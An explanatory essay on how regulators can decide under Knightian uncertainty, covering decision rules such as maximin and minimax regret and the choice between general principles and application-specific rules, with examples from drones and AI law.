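# Regulating technologies whose risks cannot be given probabilities: general principles or specific rules

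## Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Under Knightian uncertainty, a decision-maker can name the possible outcomes of a decision but has no defensible way to assign them probabilities. The term comes from the American economist Frank Knight, who distinguished this condition from ordinary risk in 1921. It matters for regulating technology because much regulation depends on probabilities. A regulator estimates how likely a harm is and what it would cost, then compares the result with the cost of preventing it. For cars, decades of accident records supply the estimate of likelihood. A new technology may have no such records, in which case lawmakers must decide without them how strict a rule should be, whether to write it as a broad duty or a detailed instruction, and whether it should cover the whole technology or one of its uses.

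### The number a regulator needs

An executive order has obliged US federal agencies since 1993 to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations, as Robinson notes in *Guidance is not enough*. At the centre of such an assessment stands a multiplication. Suppose that 10 million people use a product, that each user has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it in a given year, and that the agency values the prevention of one death at $10 million. Then:

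expected yearly cost = 10,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $10 million = $1 billion

The first two terms give 100 expected deaths a year, and the third converts them into a dollar value. A safety feature that prevents all of these deaths passes the test if it costs $600 million a year, but fails if it costs $1.5 billion.

Without the 1 in 100,000 figure, the agency still knows how many people use the product, how it values a life and what the safety feature costs. But if the chance of death is 1 in 10 million, the product kills one person a year and the expected cost is $10 million. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, it kills 10,000 people and the expected cost is $100 billion. The $600 million feature is worthwhile only in the second case, and the agency cannot work out which case it is in from the other figures, however carefully it estimates them.

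### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight (1921) wrote *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* to explain why firms earn profits when competition should push prices down to costs. He thought hazard alone could not be the answer, because firms can turn many hazards into ordinary expenses. In his example, some champagne bottles burst, but the proportion that bursts in any producer's cellar is known and nearly constant, so the producer adds the loss to the price like the cost of labour. A producer too small for the losses to even out can pool them with others through insurance. He reasoned that profit had to come from something nobody could average away, and to find it he asked how people arrive at probabilities.

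Some probabilities can be calculated without trials. A perfect die has a one in six chance of landing on six, because the throws differ only in factors that are truly indeterminate and each face is equally likely. Knight called this *a priori* probability and thought that it almost never arises in business.

Statistical probability, the second kind, comes from records. An insurer cannot deduce from first principles what proportion of buildings in a region will burn down next year, but can count past fires. Because buildings differ from one another far more than throws of a die do, the insurer sorts them into narrower classes and then adjusts for each building's peculiarities. The resulting number describes the class. Knight remarked that nobody would confidently assert that a particular building has a "real" chance of burning on a particular day. Most regulation of familiar hazards depends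 on probabilities of this sort. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein names food safety, occupational safety and air pollution as fields where cases repeat often enough for regulators to count them.

Knight called the third kind estimates. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory, for example, works through whatever figures he can get but ends with a judgement. To find out how often such judgements go wrong, he would need to count similar decisions, and he has none to count because there is, in Knight's words, "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". The manufacturer may still say that he is 80% confident. Knight accepted that people constantly say such things and act on them, but he denied that the percentage measures anything objective. Economists who attach a subjective probability to every event disagree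 with him here.

In the following chapter, Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, either by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they don't know this, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that it can't be grouped with others.

The line between the second and third kinds is less sharp than the two words suggest. Knight wrote of "all gradations" between a uniform group of fire hazards and a wholly unique exercise of judgement, and he conceded that anyone can form a class by accepting a loose enough idea of similarity. One could, for example, count how many factory extensions have succeeded. Knight found it hard to imagine a manufacturer acting on that count, though he allowed that the method might have some validity elsewhere. Regulators do use it for new rockets, which have no flight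 record. The US Code of Federal Regulations requires that the estimate of a new rocket's failure probability account for all previous flights of vehicles developed and launched in similar circumstances. Once the rocket has flown twice, the estimate must include its own record. The initial estimate is only as good as the judgement of which circumstances are similar. In practice, defending a probability thus means defending the class of cases it is based on.

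Knight also conceded that for a person who faces one decision and treats it in isolation, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. Known odds become useful over many decisions, even if those decisions don't resemble each other, since the laws of probability hold as well for a hundred wagers in a hundred different games as for a hundred in one. An agency that makes rules about ladders, pesticides and brakes can therefore expect good and bad luck to cancel out over the years, provided that each probability is sound. Knight allowed an exception for the decision that stakes a person's whole fortune or life. The nearest public equivalent is a catastrophe from which a society could not recover, where regulators cannot rely on averaging even when they know the odds.

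### Keynes on what nobody can know

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in his article *The General Theory of Employment* (1937), and treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. In his sense of the word, roulette is not uncertain at all, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately so. He wrote "We simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the date at which a new invention will become obsolete. He added that people have to act all the same, and therefore behave as if they had a list of advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. This is the same multiplication the agency performs, but with made-up probabilities.

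Knight studied uncertainty to explain profit, which he saw as the reward for bearing uncertainty successfully. According to Gerrard (2022), in *The Road Less Travelled*, Keynes instead came to the subject through philosophy and wanted to extend logic to cases of partial knowledge. He therefore tied uncertainty to the weight of the evidence behind a judgement. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads him as treating uncertain knowledge as the general case and quantifiable risk as the special one.

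### Four states of knowledge

Later writers turned these ideas into a scale that a regulator can use. Most of the definitions below come from Sunstein. The examples with dates come from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case studies of hazards that regulators were slow to control.

| State | What the regulator knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
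| Risk | The possible outcomes, with a defensible probability for each | Lung disease and cancer from asbestos, since 1965 |
| Bounded uncertainty | The possible outcomes, and a range that contains the probability, but nothing about where in the range it lies | A chance of catastrophe above 1% and below 10% |
| Knightian uncertainty | The possible outcomes, with no defensible probabilities | Antibiotics in animal feed producing resistance in humans, from 1969 |
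| Ignorance | An incomplete list of the possible outcomes | Damage to the ozone layer from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), before 1974 |

Under bounded uncertainty the multiplication still works, but it gives a range. If each user's annual chance of death is between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 20,000, then 10 million users means between 250 and 500 expected deaths a year, and the regulator has no grounds for preferring the middle of that range to either end. The wider the range, the more this matters. As Sunstein points out, a probability between 1.99% and 2% is effectively risk, while one between 1% and 99% is almost useless to a regulator. He calls the case without any useful bounds "pure" Knightian uncertainty, which is what "Knightian uncertainty" ordinarily means. He thinks this case is fairly rare in regulation and bounded uncertainty much more common.

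Ignorance affects the list of possible outcomes as well as their probabilities. An official assessing CFCs in 1970 could have put a sound probability on every harm then known and still missed ozone damage, and nothing in the figures would have shown the omission. An assessor can therefore mistake ignorance for risk. Knight briefly acknowledged the possibility when he mentioned occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that they hardly count as errors of judgement. Some writers treat ignorance as part of Knightian uncertainty, but the two are worth distinguishing because under Knightian uncertainty a legislator can at least name the harms that worry her, and so can write a rule that mentions them.

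A problem can move along this scale as evidence arrives. The European Environment Agency places mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, under ignorance before 1959 and under risk from 1965, though it puts "known" in quotation marks when it describes the probabilities as known. The records that turn uncertainty into risk are often records of people who have already been harmed. Better evidence also doesn't guarantee action. The agency's case studies include many in which officials ignored early warnings, and some in which they ignored warnings that were both late and loud.

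A problem can also move from risk back to uncertainty. If engineers redesign a product thoroughly enough, the old accident records describe a product that is no longer sold, and the regulator can no longer use them to estimate the probability of an accident.

### Why a probability may be missing

Sunstein gives three reasons why regulators may lack a probability. The first is that the event is new or unique, as the factory extension was for Knight's manufacturer. The second is that the problem involves a system whose parts interact in ways nobody can work out beforehand. For example, Sunstein quotes the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who argues that the complexity of the climate system leaves the size, distribution and timing of the costs of climate change uncertain. The third is that the causes may be so numerous and so hard to identify in advance that any number would be groundless. This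 applies to Sunstein's case of a new song by a new artist, which may be catchy but depends for its success on social influences that nobody can foresee.

These reasons often occur together, but experience helps with some more than others. Repetition helps with novelty, since every launch adds to a rocket's record. It helps much less with interacting parts, because ten years without an accident may mean only that the dangerous combination has not yet occurred. Nassim Taleb and colleagues, in a passage that Sunstein cites, warn that hidden risks may exist even when no harm has been observed. A clean record is therefore strong evidence about a simple, repeated hazard but weaker evidence about a complex system, even if the two records are equally long.

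### AI and the form of rules

Artificial intelligence is now a leading candidate for Knightian uncertainty. Much of the debate concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which companies can build into many products. A single model may draft contracts, write software and answer medical questions. Frontier AI means general-purpose AI systems at or near the most advanced capabilities of their time, so the systems that qualify change as the technology improves. Sunstein notes that some people think AI poses an uncertain risk of catastrophe, up to human extinction. He asks whether the probability of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing.

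A legislature that shares that doubt about a technology still has to decide what kind of law to write, and writers who agree about the uncertainty disagree about which kind it calls for. Some infer that rules should be general principles, such as a duty to take reasonable care, whose content courts and agencies settle when they apply them. Others infer that rules should be specific to applications, with one rule for AI in hiring, say, and another for AI in medical devices. Since both groups start from the same uncertainty and reach different conclusions, at least one of the two inferences must rest on a further premise.

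## How a regulator can decide without reliable probabilities

Before a legislature chooses the form of a rule, it has to decide how much protection the rule should give. Decision theorists have proposed several ways to choose the level of protection without probabilities, which they call decision rules. These guide the regulator's own reasoning and place no duty on anyone else.

We can compare them with a simple example. A regulator must either allow a new technology or ban it. If she allows it, society will either gain a net $100 billion or lose a net $60 billion, and she has no defensible probability for either outcome. If she bans it, society neither gains nor loses. In a second version, the possible gain is the same but the possible loss is $1 trillion.

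### Using subjective probabilities anyway

Some theorists deny that the regulator has a special problem. The American statistician Leonard J. Savage laid the basis for this view in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he inferred probabilities from choices. Suppose that an official prefers a bet that pays $100 if the technology proves harmful to a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of $100, but prefers a ticket with a 20% chance to the bet. Her choices imply that she puts the probability of harm between 10% and 20%, and further choices would narrow the range. Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy seven postulates, a single set of probabilities fits all those preferences. The person then chooses as if she were maximising expected utility, the average value of the outcomes weighted by those probabilities.

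According to SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, an essay from a European forum of financial economists, theorists came to define rationality by such premises. Savage's collaborator, the economist Milton Friedman, accordingly ignored Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty "because I do not believe it is valid". He thought economists may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a numerical probability.

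On this view the regulator assigns her own probability to the bad outcome and calculates the expected value of allowing the technology. If her probability is 10%, the expected value in the first version is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 84, so she allows the technology. In the second version it is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so she bans it.

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, by the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg (1961), describes reasonable choices that fit no set of probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Offered $100 for a winning bet, most people would rather bet on red than on black. Given a second choice, between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most choose "black or yellow". If these choices expressed probabilities, the first would mean that red is more likely than black. The second would mean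 the opposite, since yellow counts equally on both sides, so no probabilities fit both choices. Both preferred bets have known odds, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for black or yellow. Some people, including Savage himself by Ellsberg's account, kept to their choices after seeing that these choices broke Savage's postulates.

Howard Raiffa, another decision theorist, was tempted by these choices but thought that people should correct them. He imagined two packages of bets, with a fair coin toss deciding which bet in the package is played. The first package gives a bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. The second gives a bet on black for heads and on "red or yellow" for tails. Anyone with the usual preferences prefers both bets in the first package. But whichever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer a 50% chance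 of $100. Ellsberg replied that the coin changed the original choices. His reply seems fair for a regulator, who is deciding about one technology and usually has no second bet to offset what she doesn't know about it.

Even if everyone's choices did reveal probabilities, those numbers might be a poor basis for policy. The philosopher Jon Elster observed that one could get a political scientist to state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would think of acting on it. Sunstein adds that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. The dogs may still face real uncertainty, because an inferred probability describes the chooser and need not match anything in the world. It may also reflect the chooser's biases. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* notes that people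 tend to overestimate small risks that come to public attention, and that a severe possible outcome can make them overlook how unlikely it is.

Savage's side still has one good point, which is that most regulatory problems are not like Norway in the year 3000. Sunstein concedes this, and says that regulators who lack a single probability can often assign probabilities to the possible probabilities. If one accident model gives a 2% chance of disaster and another gives 8%, and a regulator has grounds to trust the first three times as much, she can work with 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 8% = 3.5%. This estimate is only as good as her grounds for trusting the first model more. If she has none, the weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are themselves guesses.

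### Treating the outcomes as equally likely

Under the principle of insufficient reason, a person who knows nothing about the probabilities should treat every outcome as equally likely. In the example, each outcome gets a probability of 50%. Allowing the technology is then worth 20 in the first version and −450 in the second, so the regulator allows it in the first and bans it in the second.

Sunstein cites survey evidence that some people reason like this, but he calls the principle essentially arbitrary. By assumption, the regulator has no reason to think the outcomes equally likely, or to think one nine times as likely as the other. The answer also depends on how she lists the outcomes. Suppose that the loss of 60 could result from an accident, criminal misuse or the collapse of an older industry. If she lists these as three outcomes alongside the single good one, each of the four gets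 25%, and allowing the technology is worth 25 − 45 = −20. She now bans it in the first version as well, although she has learned nothing new about the technology.

A defender of the principle of indifference can restrict it to cases with a natural symmetry. The black and yellow balls in Ellsberg's urn may qualify, since nothing suggests that there are more of one colour than the other. The possible consequences of a new technology rarely have this symmetry.

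### Break-even analysis

Instead of supplying a probability, the regulator can ask how high it would have to be to change her decision. If *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, allowing the technology and banning it come out equal when

(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 60 = 0

which gives *p* = 100/160, or 62.5%. In the second version, *p* = 100/1,100, or about 9%. Below the break-even probability, allowing the technology has the higher expected value, and above it the ban does.

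Defending a claim that a probability is below some threshold is often easier than defending a particular figure. Suppose the regulator has good evidence that *p* is between 1% and 5%. Allowing the technology is then worth between 92 and 98.4 in the first version and between 45 and 89 in the second. Allowing it is the better choice throughout that range in both versions, so the regulator can decide without a more precise figure.

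A regulator can sometimes decide without knowing how likely each outcome is. Sunstein imagines a cybersecurity regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of anywhere from $150 million to $5 billion. It is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The same reasoning supports allowing a technology that costs $500 million if its benefits start at $600 million and might reach $500 billion.

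The method is sensitive to the size of the loss, though. With a gain of 100 and a probability between 1% and 5%, any loss below 1,900 favours allowing the technology and any loss above 9,900 favours a ban. For losses between those figures, the probability range is too wide to decide the question. The arithmetic also treats a loss of 1,000 as ten times as bad as a loss of 100, which may be wrong for a disaster from which society could not recover. If the regulator counts the loss of 1,000 as 3,000, the break-even probability falls to about 3.2%, near the middle of her range, and she can no longer decide from her evidence alone.

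Under pure Knightian uncertainty, the regulator has a threshold but no probability to compare it with. Sunstein concludes that break-even analysis cannot solve the case of a technology whose costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion or more. People can still use the threshold to see what they disagree about. Someone who wants a ban on grounds of expected value has to believe that the bad outcome is more likely than not in the first version, while a one in ten chance is enough in the second.

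### Waiting for more information

A regulator who expects better evidence may prefer to postpone the decision. The 2003 version of *Circular A-4*, the US government's guide to regulatory analysis, told agencies that when uncertainty comes from a lack of data, they might consider deferring the decision as an explicit alternative, and warned that delay and further study also have costs. The Office of Management and Budget issued a new version in November 2023, but rescinded it in early 2025 and returned to the 2003 text, as *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* (2025) recounts. Cordes (2026), who reviewed the draft of the 2023 version for the Office, also describes the reversal.

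Waiting can be very valuable. Suppose that a study costing 2 would show within a year whether the technology is good or bad, and that banning it for that year would sacrifice 10 of the possible gain. If the technology is good, the regulator ends up with 100 − 10 − 2 = 88. If it is bad, she makes the ban permanent and loses only the 2 spent on the study. She therefore does at most 12 worse than with perfect foresight, whereas allowing the technology at once could lead to a loss of 60 or 1,000.

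The case for waiting for a study depends on the study giving an answer, and on the regulator knowing roughly how much harm a year's delay would do. Sunstein doubts that regulators usually know this, because they would need the same missing information to estimate the harm. In the coronavirus pandemic, delay could lead to large numbers of deaths. Some law also has to apply in the meantime. A temporary ban may keep people from using a beneficial technology, while leaving it on the market may expose them to harm, as happened with asbestos for decades.

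One compromise is to permit the technology on a small scale. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) analyses a model in which a regulator and a developer have different interests but both learn about a technology from the developer's experiments. In the model, a fixed tax on risky research combined with a hard quota on experiments works well however the learning unfolds. The quota limits exposure to the risk. Because the fixed tax barely distorts the developer's decision to stop, any news bad enough to make her give up would also make the regulator want to stop. The arrangement resembles a regulatory sandbox, in which firms try out a product within limits set by a regulator. It helps less against harms that appear only when millions of people use a product or when it interacts with other systems, because a small trial may not reveal them.

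### Maximin and the precautionary principle

When waiting is too dangerous, the regulator may use maximin, which chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of a ban is 0, which is better than −60 or −1,000, so she bans the technology in both versions. She would ban it even if it might yield 100,000, because possible gains don't affect the choice. She would also refuse the study, since its worst result is −2.

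Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best, is hard to accept as a general policy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields either 7 or 6 with one that yields either 15 or 5. Someone who follows maximin takes the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher John Rawls defended maximin for special circumstances only. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what position they would occupy in it, and he named three features that would make maximin a sensible way for them to choose:

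1. They cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
2. They care very little about what they might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options they reject could have outcomes that they could hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb, and thought the case for it strongest when all three features are present to the highest degree.

Precautionary principles say, roughly, that a lack of proof is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm, and critics often complain that this is too vague to apply. In 2006, Stephen Gardiner proposed a version for environmental policy that calls for precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold. He illustrates its appeal with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or being shot and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without probabilities, the extra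 $50 does not seem worth the risk of being shot.

Gardiner thinks that climate change plausibly meets the conditions, because reliable probabilities are missing, the damage may be catastrophic, and stabilising emissions would be expensive but manageable for the world economy. In the regulator's example, whether the conditions are met depends on what the numbers represent as well as their size. If the 100 consists of small conveniences and the 1,000 of mass deaths, she has a strong case for a ban. But if the 100 includes a treatment for a common cancer, she can hardly claim to care little about it, so Gardiner's principle does not apply.

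He adds that the threat must be realistic, since otherwise any invented disaster would justify any precaution. Hopster reports that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree. Sunstein sees a puzzle, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has already judged its probability. The philosopher David Resnik offers a partial solution. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would test a threat's plausibility by asking whether it fits accepted science and has precedents, and he allows that people can find a threat plausible while thinking it all but impossible. This lets regulators debate a threat without giving it a numerical probability, though they must still decide how plausible it has to be.

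Gardiner supports his principle by arguing that it matches people's intuitions about clear cases. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a collection of precautionary practices from navigation fits those intuitions better than any single principle.

### Objections to maximin

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under Knightian uncertainty, starting with the one he finds weakest.

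The argument for maximin may be trivial. If society can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, it should obviously do so, and Rawls's theory isn't needed to justify the choice. Sunstein thinks real disputes are seldom like this, because removing the danger usually costs a great deal. Strict action on climate change would raise energy prices and probably increase unemployment and poverty. Anyone who recommends maximin in such cases has to drop Rawls's second condition and defend the rule even when people care very much about what they give up. Sunstein calls this stronger claim "not obviously right".

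Economists such as Richard Musgrave objected that only someone with infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. The regulator in the example would ban the technology even if the chance of the bad outcome were one in a million, and hardly anyone is that cautious. Sunstein rejects the objection because it uses a probability the regulator is assumed not to have. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* supports him by separating two reasons for attending to the worst case. People may lack sharp probabilities and choose to be pessimistic about them, or they may give extra weight to bad outcomes even when they know the odds, which is the reason Musgrave's objection addresses.

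The objection to maximin applies again under bounded uncertainty, as Sunstein accepts. If the probability of losing 1,000 is between 0.02% and 0.05%, the expected loss is at most 0.5, while the expected gain is nearly 100. A regulator following maximin would still ban the technology.

The third objection is Friedman's claim that Knightian uncertainty does not exist. Sunstein rejects it because the numbers that people's choices reveal are not objective probabilities. The fourth objection, which he takes most seriously, is that pure Knightian uncertainty is too rare for the argument to apply often. He grants this, and replies only that such cases do occur and that people are living through some of them now.

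He proposes that the regulator ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much she loses by guarding against it. She can often answer both questions without probabilities. In the first version of the example, she would give up a possible 100 to avoid a possible 60, so the case for maximin is weak. In the second, she would give up the same 100 to avoid a possible 1,000, so the case is much stronger. She must still know roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, which may be impossible when, for instance, she has to compare deaths in a pandemic with the effects of enormous spending to control it.

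Sunstein also considers a society that applies maximin to one hazard after another. It might face 20 possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and 20 lesser disasters, some with a 90% chance of occurring. If it spends whatever it takes to remove the catastrophes, it may have nothing left for the disasters it can confidently expect. This is a serious problem for any agency with a limited budget, and looking at each hazard separately hides it. Sunstein still concludes that strong protective measures are acceptable where a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting would be imprudent, even if some precautions prove unnecessary.

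### Maximax and mixtures

Maximax, the optimist's counterpart, chooses the option with the best possible outcome, so the regulator allows the technology in both versions. The problem is that she would allow it however large the possible loss, even if it included human extinction.

Maximax, the rule of choosing the option with the best possible outcome, makes more sense when the downsides hardly differ. Sunstein describes a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might cost $10 million. A country can easily absorb a loss of $10 million, and a ban would give up the chance of a benefit 200 times as large. He thinks that a regulator might reasonably favour maximax in that case. *Freerolls and binds* (Duke and Sunstein, 2022) borrows the term "freeroll" from poker for a situation in which a player can win but cannot lose. Policymakers who lack information can look for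 freerolls and avoid the reverse, in which they can only lose, but few disputed technologies have so little downside.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951. The regulator gives the best outcome a weight between 0 and 1 to express her optimism, gives the remaining weight to the worst outcome, and adds the two weighted values. A weight of 0 gives maximin, and a weight of 1 gives maximax. In the first version of the example she allows the technology if her weight on the best outcome is above 0.375, and in the second if it is above about 0.91. Each threshold is 1 minus the break-even probability for that version (0.375 is 1 minus 62.5%). With only two outcomes, choosing a degree of optimism therefore amounts to choosing a probability, and the regulator has no better basis for one choice than for the other.

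### Minimax regret

Savage also proposed minimax regret, a rule that accounts for missed opportunities. The regret of a decision is how much less it yields than the best available decision would have yielded in the same circumstances. A regulator following the rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

| Decision | Regret if the technology is good | Regret if it is bad | Largest regret |
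|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 60 (second version: 1,000) | 60 (second version: 1,000) |
| Ban | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the first version, the regulator allows the technology, because 60 is less than 100. In the second, she bans it, because 1,000 is more than 100. Minimax regret looks more sensible here than maximin, which led her to ban the technology in both versions. It also gives her a reason to learn. If she can commission the one-year study, she chooses it in both versions, because its largest regret is only 12. *Learning Against Nature* (2026) prefers minimax regret to maximin for a similar reason. In its model, a person who prepares for the worst must assume that her data contain no information, so she ignores them. Minimax regret takes into account what she could lose by ignoring data that might have been informative.

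A weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose that in the first version the regulator could also ban the technology and subsidise a rival to it, which would yield 50 if the original technology is bad and −40 if it is good. The largest regret for this option is 140, so she rejects it. But it would be the best option if the technology is bad, so adding it raises the largest regret for allowing the technology from 60 to 110. The largest regret for a plain ban is still 100, so she switches from allowing the technology to banning it. The decision can therefore depend on which unattractive alternatives someone happened to put on the agenda, though a defender of the rule might reply that a new option does create a new opportunity to miss.

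The rule is also difficult to apply to problems much larger than this example. *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) points out that researchers have derived exact minimax regret rules for very few problems, so policymakers often cannot use them. It develops a way to approximate the rules by computer, but the method still needs a list of the possible circumstances and a value for every outcome. Maximin needs less information, because the regulator only has to rank the outcomes from best to worst.

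### When the precaution may be harmful

So far, a ban has been treated as having a known result of 0. Precautions seem easy to justify when they harm nobody, as with the smoke alarms and seatbelts in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing principle*, but banning a technology usually does some harm. Sunstein says that strict regulation of genetically modified food might remove a cheap source of nutrition for people in extreme poverty, and he warns that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in health and safety.

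The recommendation to ban the technology in the example came partly from the assumption that banning was safe. Suppose instead that a ban would leave people with an older product that might cause a loss of 80. In the first version, a regulator who follows maximin would then allow the new technology, because −60 is better than −80. If a ban could lead to a loss of 1,000, perhaps because the technology would have stopped a pandemic, then both options in the second version have the same worst case, and maximin doesn't help her choose.

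An example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, worked through in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concerns a lake that seems to be dying for unknown reasons. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might fail, or might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway. It would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17, because the lake may die anyway. The worst result of doing nothing is −12, so a regulator using maximin would do nothing. A regulator using minimax regret would add the chemical. Adding it needlessly brings a regret of 5, while failing to save a lake that could have been saved brings a regret of 7.

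Hansson takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case, so he considers doing nothing the precautionary choice. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that people forgo. They also recommend measures that do some good even if they fail in their main purpose, such as climate policies that also reduce local pollution. This is sound advice where such measures exist, because less is lost if the regulator turns out to be wrong. The philosopher Martin Peterson argued in 2006 that the precautionary principle conflicts with other requirements of rational choice and so cannot serve as a decision rule at all. Boyer-Kassem disputes three of his premises in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*

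### Strictness and wording

Suppose the regulator wants strict protection against the loss of 1,000. The legislature could make it illegal to release any product that creates an unreasonable danger of catastrophe, and leave courts to decide what is unreasonable. Or it could list forbidden designs and set numerical limits for the rest. Either law could be severe or mild, and could cover every use of the technology or only a few. Maximin and minimax regret compare outcomes, and the example does not specify which outcome each law would produce.

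To choose between a vague duty and a detailed list in the same way, the regulator would have to enter each in the table as a separate option and estimate its results. For that she would need to know how firms respond to a vague duty, how well courts and agencies apply one, and how quickly a detailed list goes out of date. She cannot infer any of this from her uncertainty about the technology.

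## Two separate choices: how detailed a rule is and what it applies to

A legislature that chooses between "general principles" and "specific rules" is deciding both how much of a rule's content to fix in advance and what the rule should apply to. A rule can be loosely worded and cover only a single use of a single machine, or precisely worded and cover everybody. The two decisions are easy to confuse because people call a rule general both when its wording is loose and when its coverage is wide.

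### Eight rules for a small drone

A small-drone pilot told to "take reasonable care" may learn what that required only after something has gone wrong, whereas a pilot given a height limit knows before takeoff how high the drone may fly. Many rules fall between these two levels of detail. For example, "keep a safe distance from people" gives a pilot more guidance than "take reasonable care" but less than "stay 50 metres away from people". A more detailed rule generally takes more work to write and less to apply.

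The legislature must also decide whether the rule applies to harmful conduct however it is carried out, all uses of drones, one use of drones, or the company that builds them. The table gives an invented rule for each combination of detail and target.

| What the rule applies to | As a principle | As a detailed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conduct by any means | Take reasonable care not to injure other people | Make no more than 45 decibels of noise at a neighbour's window after 10 p.m. |
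| Drones, whatever their use | Fly drones safely | Fly no drone higher than 120 metres |
| One application: delivering parcels by drone | Do not expose people below a delivery route to unreasonable danger | Lower parcels only at points at least 10 metres from a road |
| The company that builds drones | Manage the company's safety risks responsibly | Report every known crash to the aviation authority within 72 hours |

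The noise limit is as precise as the height limit but is technology-neutral, because it applies equally to a drone, a leaf blower and a party. "Fly drones safely" is technology-specific but contains almost no detail about how to do so. The rules in the last row apply to the manufacturer rather than the aircraft, and some writers propose similar rules for AI developers.

A legislature must also choose who has to comply. It could enforce the 120-metre limit against pilots, or it could make manufacturers build a limiter into every drone. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) distinguish seven groups that an AI law might target, from chip designers and cloud providers through model developers to the businesses that deploy applications and the people who use them. They warn that interventions become blunter the further they are from the final use. A built-in limiter, for example,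 would stop mountain rescue teams as well as careless hobbyists from flying above the limit.

American state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Curl and Rozenshtein complain that the media call all of these "AI legislation", although the laws have little in common. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 sets out a principle, that developers of high-risk systems must use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and adds more concrete duties such as impact assessments. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI to discriminate, a rule that applies to one use of AI but is not very detailed. New York City regulates the same use in more detail, requiring a bias audit before anyone uses an AI tool in employment decisions (cited in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

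### Why a rule for general-purpose models is both general and specific

Suppose a legislature requires the developer of any general-purpose AI model to test it for dangerous capabilities before release. This model-level rule is technology-specific, because it doesn't require testing of conventional software that could cause the same harm. But it isn't application-specific, because it applies whatever customers use the model for.

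A rule for model developers is specific compared with a single duty of care for everybody, but general compared with separate rules for hiring and medical devices. Neither description helps the legislature decide whether the rule is a good one or shows how detailed it is. The legislature could tell developers to take reasonable care that their models don't contribute to a catastrophe, or it could list the tests they must run and the scores that would block a release.

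For some older technologies, the difference between a technology and its applications hardly mattered. An elevator carries people and goods up and down, so a rule for elevators is nearly the same as a rule for one use. The difference is larger for drones, which can carry cameras, parcels or pesticides, and larger still for an AI model that thousands of companies build into unrelated products. The success or failure of an elevator law therefore can't settle whether to regulate AI by model or by application.

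### The promise of technology neutrality

Most of the legal literature on what rules should apply to is about the narrower issue of whether laws should avoid naming technologies at all, and the usual advice is that they should. *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (Greenberg, 2016) reports that supporters of this approach expect a law written around general characteristics to last longer and to treat old and new technologies equally. For example, a statute that forbids spying on people in their homes needs no amendment when drones replace ladders and long lenses, and it applies equally to neighbours who use either.

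A law that doesn't name a technology can last longer, but it leaves people less certain about what it requires. Koops (2006) examined this trade-off for information and communications technology in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, with electronic signatures as one of his cases. If a law accepts only signatures made with one named encryption method, businesses know exactly which signatures courts will accept, but the law becomes obsolete once somebody breaks the method or invents a better one. If the law instead accepts "any reliable method", it may last for decades, but a business can't be sure whether a typed name at the end of an email counts.

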